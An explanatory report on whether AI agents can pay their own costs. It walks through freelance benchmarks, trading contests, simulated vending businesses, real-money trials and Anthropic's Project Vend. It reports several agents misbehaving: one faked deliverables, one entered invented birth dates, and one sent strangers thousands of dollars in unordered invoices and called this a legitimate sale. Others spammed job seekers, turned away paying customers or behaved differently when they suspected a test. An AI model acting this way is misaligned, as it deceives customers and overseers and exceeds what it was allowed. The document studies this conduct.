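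Some of the improvement came from giving agents more resources. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes budgets of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5 for the mid-2026 results. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A freelance agent would have to pay for these resources itself.

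The index also adds up the professionals' prices for every project an agent completed, which assumes that clients would pay an agent as much as they pay a person. Another measure, called autoflation, is the percentage fall in the total bill when clients use the cheapest successful option for each project. If ten projects cost $200 each and an agent can complete four of them for $25 each, the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,300, or by 35%. This leaves out the six failed attempts, which at $25 each would cost a freelance agent another $150.

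### From a good score to a profit

An agent that completes 41.3% of the $200 jobs it wins, on a marketplace that keeps 10% of each payment, would receive about $74 per job won on average. If each bid costs $2 and one in twenty succeeds, the agent spends $40 on bids for each job it wins, which leaves $34 to pay for inference. That is well below the $150 limit for Fable 5. At the index's average price of $632.60 per job, the agent would have about $195 left, so it could make money even if it spent the full $150.

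Larger jobs are a good choice only if the agent succeeds at them as often as at small ones. That seems to hold on the index, where the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed went up. The earlier calculation for the permit agent assumed that each hour of work adds the same risk of a fatal mistake, which fits coding better than it fits the index's mix of projects. In that mix, the type of work matters more than the length. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music. The sheet-music agent should probably turn down a choir director who sends a recording instead of a scan.

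Buying more inference doesn't reliably improve an agent's work. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent's code is good enough to add to a real open-source project. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. At maximum effort it cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task and scored nearly the same as Fable 5.2 at high effort. An agent therefore has to compare costs per job rather than per token, which it can do only after trying some jobs.

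The agent would earn much more if it could tell which jobs it was going to fail, but models are bad at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators passed 8.3%, so the humans must have rejected more than half of the work the judge approved. The judge also failed to notice that GPT-5.5 had faked part of an architecture project. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was malformed.

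*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Fable 5.2's score proves it can handle previously impossible tasks. That seems right, but the index's projects are easier to sell than most work because someone has already sold them. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, and jobs such as search-engine promotion whose results take time to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks like those in the index are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. Brand and Burnham's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

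### Getting hired twice

An agent freelancing with a 41.3% acceptance rate would soon lose its clients. The chance that its first five clients all accept its work is about 1.2%, so nearly every new account would have a bad review within a few weeks. An agent that chose its jobs well enough to satisfy 80% of its clients would have a 33% chance of satisfying all of the first five. A person would also have to open the account, because Upwork verifies freelancers' identities.

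Clients seem to be relying slightly less on reputation. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand in those categories fell by about 7%.

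This helps a cheap newcomer only slightly, and it helps every other cheap newcomer as well. The early agents on the Remote Labor Index did best at sound effects, logos, report writing and finding data. Clients can now get much of that from a chatbot, and any agent running the same model can offer it. Well-paid work may be moving to projects related to AI, where OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours. An agent might find better-paid jobs there, though a client with a large budget has more reason to ask who is doing the work.

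*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) studied bidding in a simulated market. In each round, an agent could bid on up to five jobs or train a skill instead. Simulated clients chose agents by price and a reputation score out of five, which depended on the agent's recent paid work and training results. The game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, so an agent that trained for too long might never earn anything from its training. Real freelancers also have to choose between building a record and making money, but the simulation supplied the jobs automatically, and every client was willing to hire an AI.

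### Trading without customers

A trading agent doesn't need reviews, advertising or refunds to attract customers, because it can nearly always find somebody to trade with at the market price. But it does need to predict prices better than the people and firms it trades with.

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, which the American start-up Nof1 ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and the same instructions and market data, and the models chose their own trades. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money, so small price changes could produce large gains or losses.

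| Model | Return after about 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The six models started with a combined $60,000 and ended with about $43,000. Bitcoin ended the contest at roughly its starting price, so holding it would have beaten four of the six. The returns are calculated after trading fees but don't deduct the cost of the models' inference, which Nof1 paid for.

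Qwen's 22% return is weak evidence of skill, because it was the best of six. The six returns average −28%, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If six equally skilled traders drew their returns at random from a bell curve with that average and spread, the best would typically gain around 16%, only slightly less than Qwen did.

The second contest gives another reason for doubt. In November and December 2025, Nof1 had eight models trade American shares for two weeks. An experimental version of Grok won with a return of about 12%, although Grok 4 had lost nearly half its money in the first contest. Technology shares rose during those two weeks, so some of the gain required no skill.

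Even a skilled trader can't prove much in 17 days. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. A ratio of 1 held over many years is very good. But after 17 days a trader with that ratio has only about a 59% chance of being ahead of the safe asset, compared with 50% for someone guessing. The time needed to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence is

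years ≈ (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

which comes to four years for a ratio of 1 and sixteen years for a ratio of 0.5. An agent that changes models every few months would never collect enough results from any one of them.

The models in these contests are more than a year old, and current ones may well trade better, but other traders can rent those too. Established firms such as XTX Markets also have faster connections and far more data and computing power. A strategy that works tends to stop working as more traders adopt it, because their orders move the price.

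Small traders also have to earn enough to pay for their inference. An agent that read 10,000 tokens of fresh market data every three minutes at Fable 5.2's full price would spend $38.40 a day, or about $14,000 a year. With $10,000 to invest, it would need to make 140% a year just to cover that. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already aren't worth doing at Fable 5.2's price, and trading with a small account is probably one of them. A cheaper model that checked prices once a day would cost almost nothing, but it would have to find opportunities that traders checking every second had missed.

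Prediction markets give an agent more time to think. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. If an agent correctly puts the chance at 65%, it gains an average of 5 cents per contract before fees. In Chen and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 used $2.20 of inference per financial question. At that rate, the agent would have to buy 44 contracts, for $26.40, to cover the cost of researching one question. A market on an obscure subject might not have that many for sale at 60 cents, and the price in a popular market is less likely to be wrong.

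The agent would also have trouble finding out whether it was good at betting. It would need nearly 400 independent bets to distinguish a true win rate of 65% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, and researching them would cost about $845. The money staked on each bet would be tied up until the event was decided.

### Publishing, subscriptions and rewards

An agent that writes a guide or records a song pays to produce it once and can then sell any number of copies. But it has to find a buyer for each copy, which limits how much this saving helps. If the permit agent sold its research as a $19 download, each copy would cost almost nothing to make, but each sale would still cost $20 in advertising. The agent would lose about a dollar per copy.

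An agent could rely on a shop or a streaming service to bring an audience, but so could anyone else with a model. Amazon limits authors who publish their own e-books to three new titles a day, a rule it introduced in 2023 as AI-written books multiplied. Spotify pays roughly 0.3 to 0.5 cents per stream but nothing for a song with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, so an agent could release thousands of songs and earn no royalties if each falls below that threshold.

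A subscription changes the arithmetic because the agent finds the customer once and can charge them every month. What the customer is worth depends on how long they stay:

value of a customer = monthly margin ÷ share who cancel each month

If the permit agent offered stallholders a $19 monthly service that warned them of rule changes and cost $4 to provide, its margin would be $15 a month per subscriber. If a tenth of subscribers cancelled each month, the average subscriber would stay ten months and be worth $150. People are slower to sign up for a subscription than to buy a report, so suppose only 1% of visitors subscribe. At 80 cents a click, the agent would spend $80 on advertising per subscriber and make $70. If a fifth cancelled each month, a subscriber would be worth $75 and the agent would lose $5 on each one.

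Rivals can quickly raise the cancellation rate by copying the service. At $6.72 per attempt, rebuilding a service the size of fifty FrontierCode tasks would cost about $336, or $672 if half the attempts failed. The code therefore gives the agent little protection, but stallholders who have already entered their permits and renewal dates might not bother to switch. Selling the service to other agents over x402 would avoid the need to advertise, but many sellers there earn almost nothing.

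Bug bounties are rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. These companies have already offered to pay, so an agent doesn't have to persuade them to want its work. In 2025 an automated tester from the security company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a large bounty website. However, XBOW's staff checked the reports before submitting them, and the leaderboard ranks testers by reputation rather than profit.

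Only the first person to report a flaw normally gets the reward, so an agent can very easily lose this income to copies of itself. An agent that spends $20 per search and finds a flaw in one search out of ten spends $200 per flaw, so a $500 reward leaves it $300. If four other agents running the same model find the same flaws, each of the five is first a fifth of the time and earns $100 per flaw on average, half of what it spent. Bounty programs can also close. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports, a large number of them written with AI.

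Fraud and theft can bring in money without a willing customer. That matters for safety because an agent under pressure to cover its costs may find them easier than honest work that sells for about what it costs to produce.

### What $400 a month would take

Suppose an agent must earn $400 a month, after the direct costs of each sale, to pay for hosting and the inference it uses between jobs. The table below uses the figures above and assumes $25 of inference for each freelance job.

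| Source of income | Who pays | What the agent would need | Main obstacle | How fast rivals can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work at 41.3% acceptance | Clients | 43 jobs of $200 a month | Bad reviews | At once, with the same model |
| Freelance work at 80% acceptance | Clients | 5 jobs of $200 a month | Knowing which jobs to refuse | Slowly, if good reviews matter |
| Trading | Other traders | $48,000, earning 10% a year more than holding the assets | Better-equipped traders | As soon as others notice the pattern |
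| Streamed music | A streaming service | 100,000 streams a month | Attracting listeners | At once |
| Subscriptions | Regular customers | 58 subscribers, with a tenth replaced each month | The first sale | Days for the software, longer for the customers |
| Bug bounties | Companies | 4 flaws every three months, always reported first | Duplicate reports | At once, with the same model |

The two freelance rows differ only in how often clients accept the work, but the agent needs more than eight times as many jobs at the lower acceptance rate. At 41.3%, about 25 of its 43 clients would reject its work each month, and the marketplace would probably close its account within the year. If models keep improving as they have since October 2025, they may reach 80% fairly soon, but competition between agents would then probably push the price well below $200.

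Subscriptions look more promising for a small agent, since 58 customers is not many and most of them would still be paying the following month. But finding the first 58 would cost about $4,640 in advertising, more than fifteen times the permit agent's seed capital.

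## What happened in simulations and in short trials with real money?

The best agents make a profit in simulated businesses, where customers turn up whether or not the agent looks for them. But in three trials with real money in 2026, agents ran 23 businesses for one to three days, and every business lost money. These agents had to attract strangers, and in one trial seven agents drew a total of 11 genuine visitors.

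### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2* to find out whether a model can keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. The simulation gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it on its bank balance a year later.

The agent pays $2 a day for the machine. It looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, moves the delivered goods from a storeroom to the machine and sells them to simulated customers. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, for example by offering one deal and then substituting a worse one. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent doesn't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

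In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The tenth-best model averaged $7,343. Andon Labs found that the leading models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. They also bought at good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers.

The test's designers estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, reaching $63,000 would take nearly five more years, though GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 suggests that progress may be speeding up.

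These balances don't include inference costs, which Andon Labs charts separately. A model averages 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. Input tokens would add $1,200 without caching if the model acted 3,000 times in the year and read 50,000 tokens each time. GPT-6 Astra made $15,015 on top of its starting $500, so at Fable's prices it would still have a profit of at least about $9,800, and the tenth-best model would also stay in profit.

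The real bill may be much lower, because the 60 million output tokens probably include text that the models read, which costs a fifth as much as text they write at Fable's prices. A run contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so 60 million output tokens would mean at least 10,000 per message. That is a lot for routine messages such as emails to suppliers, unless the models reason at great length before each step.

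An agent choosing which model to run on should compare how much money each would leave after inference costs. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came sixth with $8,314. GPT-6 Astra would still be the better choice unless running it cost over $7,200 a year more than running GLM-5.2.

### Agents that paid for their own model calls

The simulation in *AI Agent Economics* charged agents for inference, and they fell far short of covering their costs. Each simulated world had six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of credit and paid 3 units a day plus 0.08 units for each call to its model. The only new credit came from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, which paid out only if a checking program accepted the answer. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of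 the roughly 3,840 they were charged. The average agent lasted 11 days, compared with about 8 if it had spent at the same rate and earned nothing.

Each world had enough work to support its agents. The puzzles were worth 70 units a day and six agents used about 29, but the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds. They also gave and lent each other credit. Of 34 transfers to an agent that couldn't pay the next day's charge, 30 kept it running for at least another day. But these transfers only moved credit between agents, so they couldn't keep the whole group alive.

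### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) requires an agent to think of something to sell, which neither simulation does, and its customers are real. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and an email address. The agent running it could start other agents to help. Because the organisers had supplied the identity, seed capital and means of payment, the agents mainly had to choose a product and find buyers. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't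 get by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $1,282 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. Ten sold nothing, and the other five made 12 sales worth $825.91, all through Google's advertising service.

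Claude earned $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes, $316 from four energy-code reports for builders, and about $44 from five smaller sales. The energy-code business, Rescheck Desk, is almost a real version of the permit agent. It charged an average of $79 a report and sold four in just over three days, faster than the permit agent's one every two days. But Rescheck Desk lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or $112 per sale. The permit agent spends only $47 per sale, including inference.

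Rescheck Desk's $450 doesn't include the cost of inference. At the hourly rate in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial, 77 hours would have added about $425. The business made four sales and would have needed about 11 to break even with that cost included.

Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. This means its 11 sales came from about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would still have lost about $70, not counting the cost of inference.

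Bad luck probably doesn't explain the low rate. If Claude's pages converted 4% of visitors, the chance of 11 or fewer sales from 650 clicks would be well under 1%. But the comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage, because a typical business has had time to collect reviews and improve its pages, while Claude's shops were at most three days old.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Faisal quotes the organisers' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the organisers added that this conclusion came more from pessimism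 than from data.

The pessimism was accurate for those three days. Claude's businesses got back about 41 cents for every dollar they spent, so more advertising would probably have increased Astra's losses too. But an agent paying its own bills can't stay idle for long, and Astra finished the trial knowing little about what customers would buy. Claude had found a report that sold four times.

Gemini 4 Neon lost the most and was also the most independent of the three, completing steps that the other models passed to a person. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. It also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none.

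Greater capability wouldn't get an honest agent past such a form, because the agent has no date of birth. It needs a person who can complete the form truthfully or a supplier that doesn't ask for a date of birth. Counting requests for help as failures would reward the agent that lied, unless someone also checked how agents that didn't ask for help had managed without it.

The published losses also exclude the cost of inference for all 15 businesses. At the rate in the seven-agent trial, inference would have cost about $6,400, more than twice the recorded loss. The average Claude business lost $63 a day before inference costs. With another $133 a day for inference, its $1,000 would have lasted about five days.

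### How much 77 hours can show

A three-day trial includes nearly all of a business's starting costs but almost no repeat sales. The agent has to build a website, test its advertisements and pay for clicks that don't produce sales, and the trial ends before it can use what it has learned. Many human founders would also have lost money in their first three days. Models ran all 15 businesses, so the results don't show what a capable person could have made from the same $1,000.

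Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models reliably. Claude's funeral-programme business lost $503, half of Claude's total loss. Without it, Claude's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203. Gemini's losses were more even, ranging from $130 to $311. With another five businesses each, Claude could easily have finished below Gemini or much closer to Astra.

The ranking also rewards inaction. A program that left all its money in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all three models. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem with its $2 daily fee, which would use up an idle agent's $500 in 250 days. Charging agents for inference would make MMM-Bench more realistic, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of doing nothing, because an idle agent uses few tokens. A longer trial would reduce that advantage more, because over several months an agent that found a profitable product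 early could recover its first losses and finish ahead of an idle one.

The timing may also have affected the results, because the trial ran at the start of the Christmas season, when people buy more gifts but other sellers advertise more. One of Claude's businesses, Santa Picked Up, made four sales but lost $177.

The delivery rule excluded anything that takes more than a day to make or ship, which would include most custom physical goods. A subscription would have been allowed if it started promptly, but only its first payment would have counted. The ban on unsolicited messages removed what looks like the cheapest way to find customers, though in two earlier trials that allowed them, such messages brought in no sales.

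### Trials with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs gave its agent Saul, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing iPhone app called GutCheck to grow as a business. Saul started with $350 and 61 users, and spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid the app's testers to become customers. After 24 hours it had $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so the other $347.50 presumably went to inference.

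Saul spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It sent so many emails to people who had tested earlier versions of the app that Bottleneck Labs calls the emails spam. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times. It had begun with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free, which might attract users but couldn't bring in revenue.

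Saul also had difficulty paying for the tester campaign. It created a virtual card, but a fault in the bank's software kept it from retrieving the security code. Its login for a second card had expired, and it signed back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through Stripe, but it didn't have the password for the bank account. Eventually it emailed the testing company to ask how to pay by transfer.

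Some of this was the trial's fault, as Bottleneck Labs admits that it hadn't adequately tested the card system. But faulty software and expired logins are normal in business, and a person would have phoned the bank. Saul also failed to notice its web browser using up all the computer's memory. The computer restarted, and Saul lost three of its 24 hours. But Bottleneck Labs thought Saul managed the app's code very well, so Saul's main weakness was selling.

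The second trial, in August 2026, gave seven agents 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each ran on a different model and had $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe account and an email address. Together they sent 2,797 emails and made no sales to outsiders. Their paid ads appeared 76 times, and their sites had 11 genuine visitors.

The trial had too few visitors to show much about the quality of what the agents were selling. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time. The agents failed at the earlier step of getting people to see their products. Unlike Saul, they had a browser service meant to get past bot checks, so access to websites was probably not the whole problem.

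Several agents relied on mass email. One, running on Grok 4.5, decided to sell CV rewrites. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and emailed them an offer of a free CV check and a paid rewrite. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day.

Another agent, Quinn, ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and offered to audit code that programmers had published on GitHub. It emailed free reports to the owners, and one owner recommended the service publicly in exchange for an audit. When Quinn reached the limit on its email account, it paid for a second email service, which blocked it after another 113 messages. It then noticed that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers, and it sent strangers 50 invoices for between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. In its recorded reasoning,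 Quinn called this "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent also sent unsolicited invoices, totaling $81, after reaching its own email limit.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and cancelled the invoices before anyone had paid. If one recipient had paid the largest invoice, the $599 would have exceeded the seven agents' combined spending on everything except inference. The payment would have counted as a successful sale in a trial that measured only money received. Unless the customer ordered something and received it, revenue from outsiders is not evidence that an agent can support itself.

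Other agents did very little. One running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping saves money on inference when there are no orders to fill, but a business with no customers needs to find some. An agent that sleeps until something happens will run out of money more slowly, but it won't earn any.

Spam would probably not have helped the businesses in MMM-Bench. Since 2,797 emails produced no sales, the rate is probably below about one sale per thousand emails. By comparison, Claude's advertisements produced 17 sales per thousand clicks. The agents in MMM-Bench also had newer models, more money and a working way to advertise, so we can't tell from the trials how much each contributed to the 12 sales.

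### Why the simulated profits didn't carry over

The simulated vending machine comes with customers. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, while running its machine, recalled from the test's published description that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of 2, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by about 20%, to eight cans. An agent can find a good price by trying a few and watching the results, and customers keep buying while it learns.

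The simulated agent in Vending-Bench 2 pays $2 a day for a spot that buyers already visit. Claude's five real businesses spent about $1,710 in 77 hours and made 11 sales. Vending-Bench 2 tests buying, stocking and pricing, which the leading models do well enough to make money. It doesn't test whether an agent can get strangers to look at its product, and most of the real businesses failed at that.

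The simulation's designers also chose the business in advance, and an agent can be good at running a business without being able to tell which one is worth starting. A vending machine in a busy spot can make money, and the designers' $63,000 estimate suggests that this one can make a lot. In MMM-Bench, each agent had to find an idea that worked, and two thirds of the businesses never made a sale.

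Having customers doesn't guarantee a profit, however. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents running real vending businesses had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. Those agents used older models, but their results show that real customers can be harder to deal with than simulated ones.

Simulated agents also have a full year to run their business. If Vending-Bench 2 ended after 77 hours, most of them would probably show a loss too, because they would have paid for their first stock and sold little of it. At $5.50 an hour, running a real trial for a year would cost about $48,000 in inference for each agent, compared with at most about $5,200 for a simulated year at the prices and token counts above. A simulated agent can skip the hours that an agent in a real business spends waiting for customers to reply.

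The simulation leaves out many of the practical obstacles in the real trials. Andon Labs based the simulated problems on experience with real vending machines, and they concern suppliers, deliveries and refunds. They don't include the bot checks, expired logins and faulty cards that delayed Saul, or a blocked email account like Quinn's. The standard version also has no competing sellers. A separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. A real agent faces competition from its first advertisement, because it has to outbid other sellers for clicks.

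Simulations can also understate a model's ability. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, and 新智元 reports that it suspected throughout that it was taking a test. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the test's public description says that suppliers may cheat or go out of business and that customers may demand refunds at any time. But its caution cost it money, because it haggled weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Two weeks later, with real money, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales.

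GPT-6 Astra led the simulation in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the real-money trial. The trial was short and included few models, so this may be chance, but it is still a reason not to rely on a model's simulated rank to predict how well it will sell.

A model that recognises a test may take risks that it would avoid with real customers, or, like Claude, become too careful. Real trials reduce this problem, but nobody can repeat one under identical conditions. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a compromise called a digital clone, in which Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation and lets agents continue from there. Researchers can then rerun the same decision many times with different models, all working from real records. But the simulation can still only estimate how customers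 would have reacted to a price or advertisement that the real business never tried.

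## What happened in businesses that agents ran for months?

Since early 2025, AI agents have also run vending machines, a café, a shop and several small online businesses for weeks or months, long enough for customers to come back. Operators report steady profits only for the vending machines, and they don't seem to have subtracted the cost of inference. The café and the shop have lost money. The figures for the online businesses cover only revenue, so they don't show whether those businesses make a profit.

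### A month of selling snacks

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from Anthropic's staff over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

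Claudius did less of the buying than it appeared to. Its email tool couldn't send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs employees also came to the office to restock the shelves.

The shop lost money over about a month. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius bought for more than it was charging. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

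Claudius also gave too many discounts. It took 25% off for Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers, and so lost money on any item it sold them that was marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. Someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

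At the end of March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. In one promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent calculated that the promotion had brought in $40 and committed it to supplying goods that would cost about $493,000, roughly 35 times the total sales of all seven machines.

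The agent cancelled the orders after a customer questioned its finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. According to Andon Labs, its staff also processed refunds by hand, reminded agents that they were supposed to make a profit, and blocked an email in which one agent tried to license algorithms from MIT. Andon Labs charged the agents a fee for restocking and for help with orders, so the accounts included at least some of the cost of human labour.

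### Why the machines started to make money

In the second phase of Project Vend, which ran through the second half of 2025, loss-making weeks became rare. *Project Vend* (2025) describes several changes that Anthropic made at around the same time.

First, Claudius switched models, to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also got better tools, including a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could send payment links to collect money before ordering anything.

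Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This made its prices higher and its promised deliveries slower, but also more realistic. Anthropic considers the requirement one of the most effective changes.

Adding a manager helped much less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set Claudius sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused only a little over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business probably still lost much of what it saved on discounts and giveaways. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, and every message took computing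 power to generate.

A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius did better than Cash because it had a separate job. Even some of the tungsten cubes became profitable. Andon Labs made this much easier by buying a laser etching machine to engrave them. It was a good investment, but the agents didn't buy the machine out of their surplus.

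A long run of profitable weeks is unlikely to be luck. A business that was only breaking even would have ten profitable weeks in a row about once in a thousand tries, if each week were independent. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it subtracted the cost of inference from the profits. In one message, Cash set a sales target of $15,000 for the quarter and banned any price with a margin below 50%. If the agents had reached that target at a 50% margin, they would have made about $2,500 a month before inference. That would pay for one agent for 19 days at the hourly rate in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial, and Project Vend had three agents. An office shop may need far less inference than the agents in that trial, but whether it makes a profit could easily depend on who pays for the inference.

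The customers had changed too. Anthropic says its staff were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* suggests this may be the only reason the shop became profitable. That seems too strong, because procedures and visible costs would help the shop with any customers. But nobody tested the changes separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

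Humans still made the deliveries and stocked the shelves. They also placed the orders, since Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers. Customers sometimes stopped the agents from making bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to a contract for 400 pounds of onions at a price fixed months ahead, until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

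### The newsroom, and a claim about humans

Anthropic then lent Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tried both the original set-up and the improved one. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Ordinary shoppers wouldn't try so hard, but a business open to the public has to withstand the few who do, because word spreads about a machine that gives things away.

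In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson gave a much more favourable account of the machine in Anthropic's office. He said that within six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remarks but gives no sales, cost or profit figures to support them.

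Andon Labs repeated in September 2026 that leading models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's announcement. The best support for this claim is Anthropic's chart of weekly profits, which stops in December 2025.

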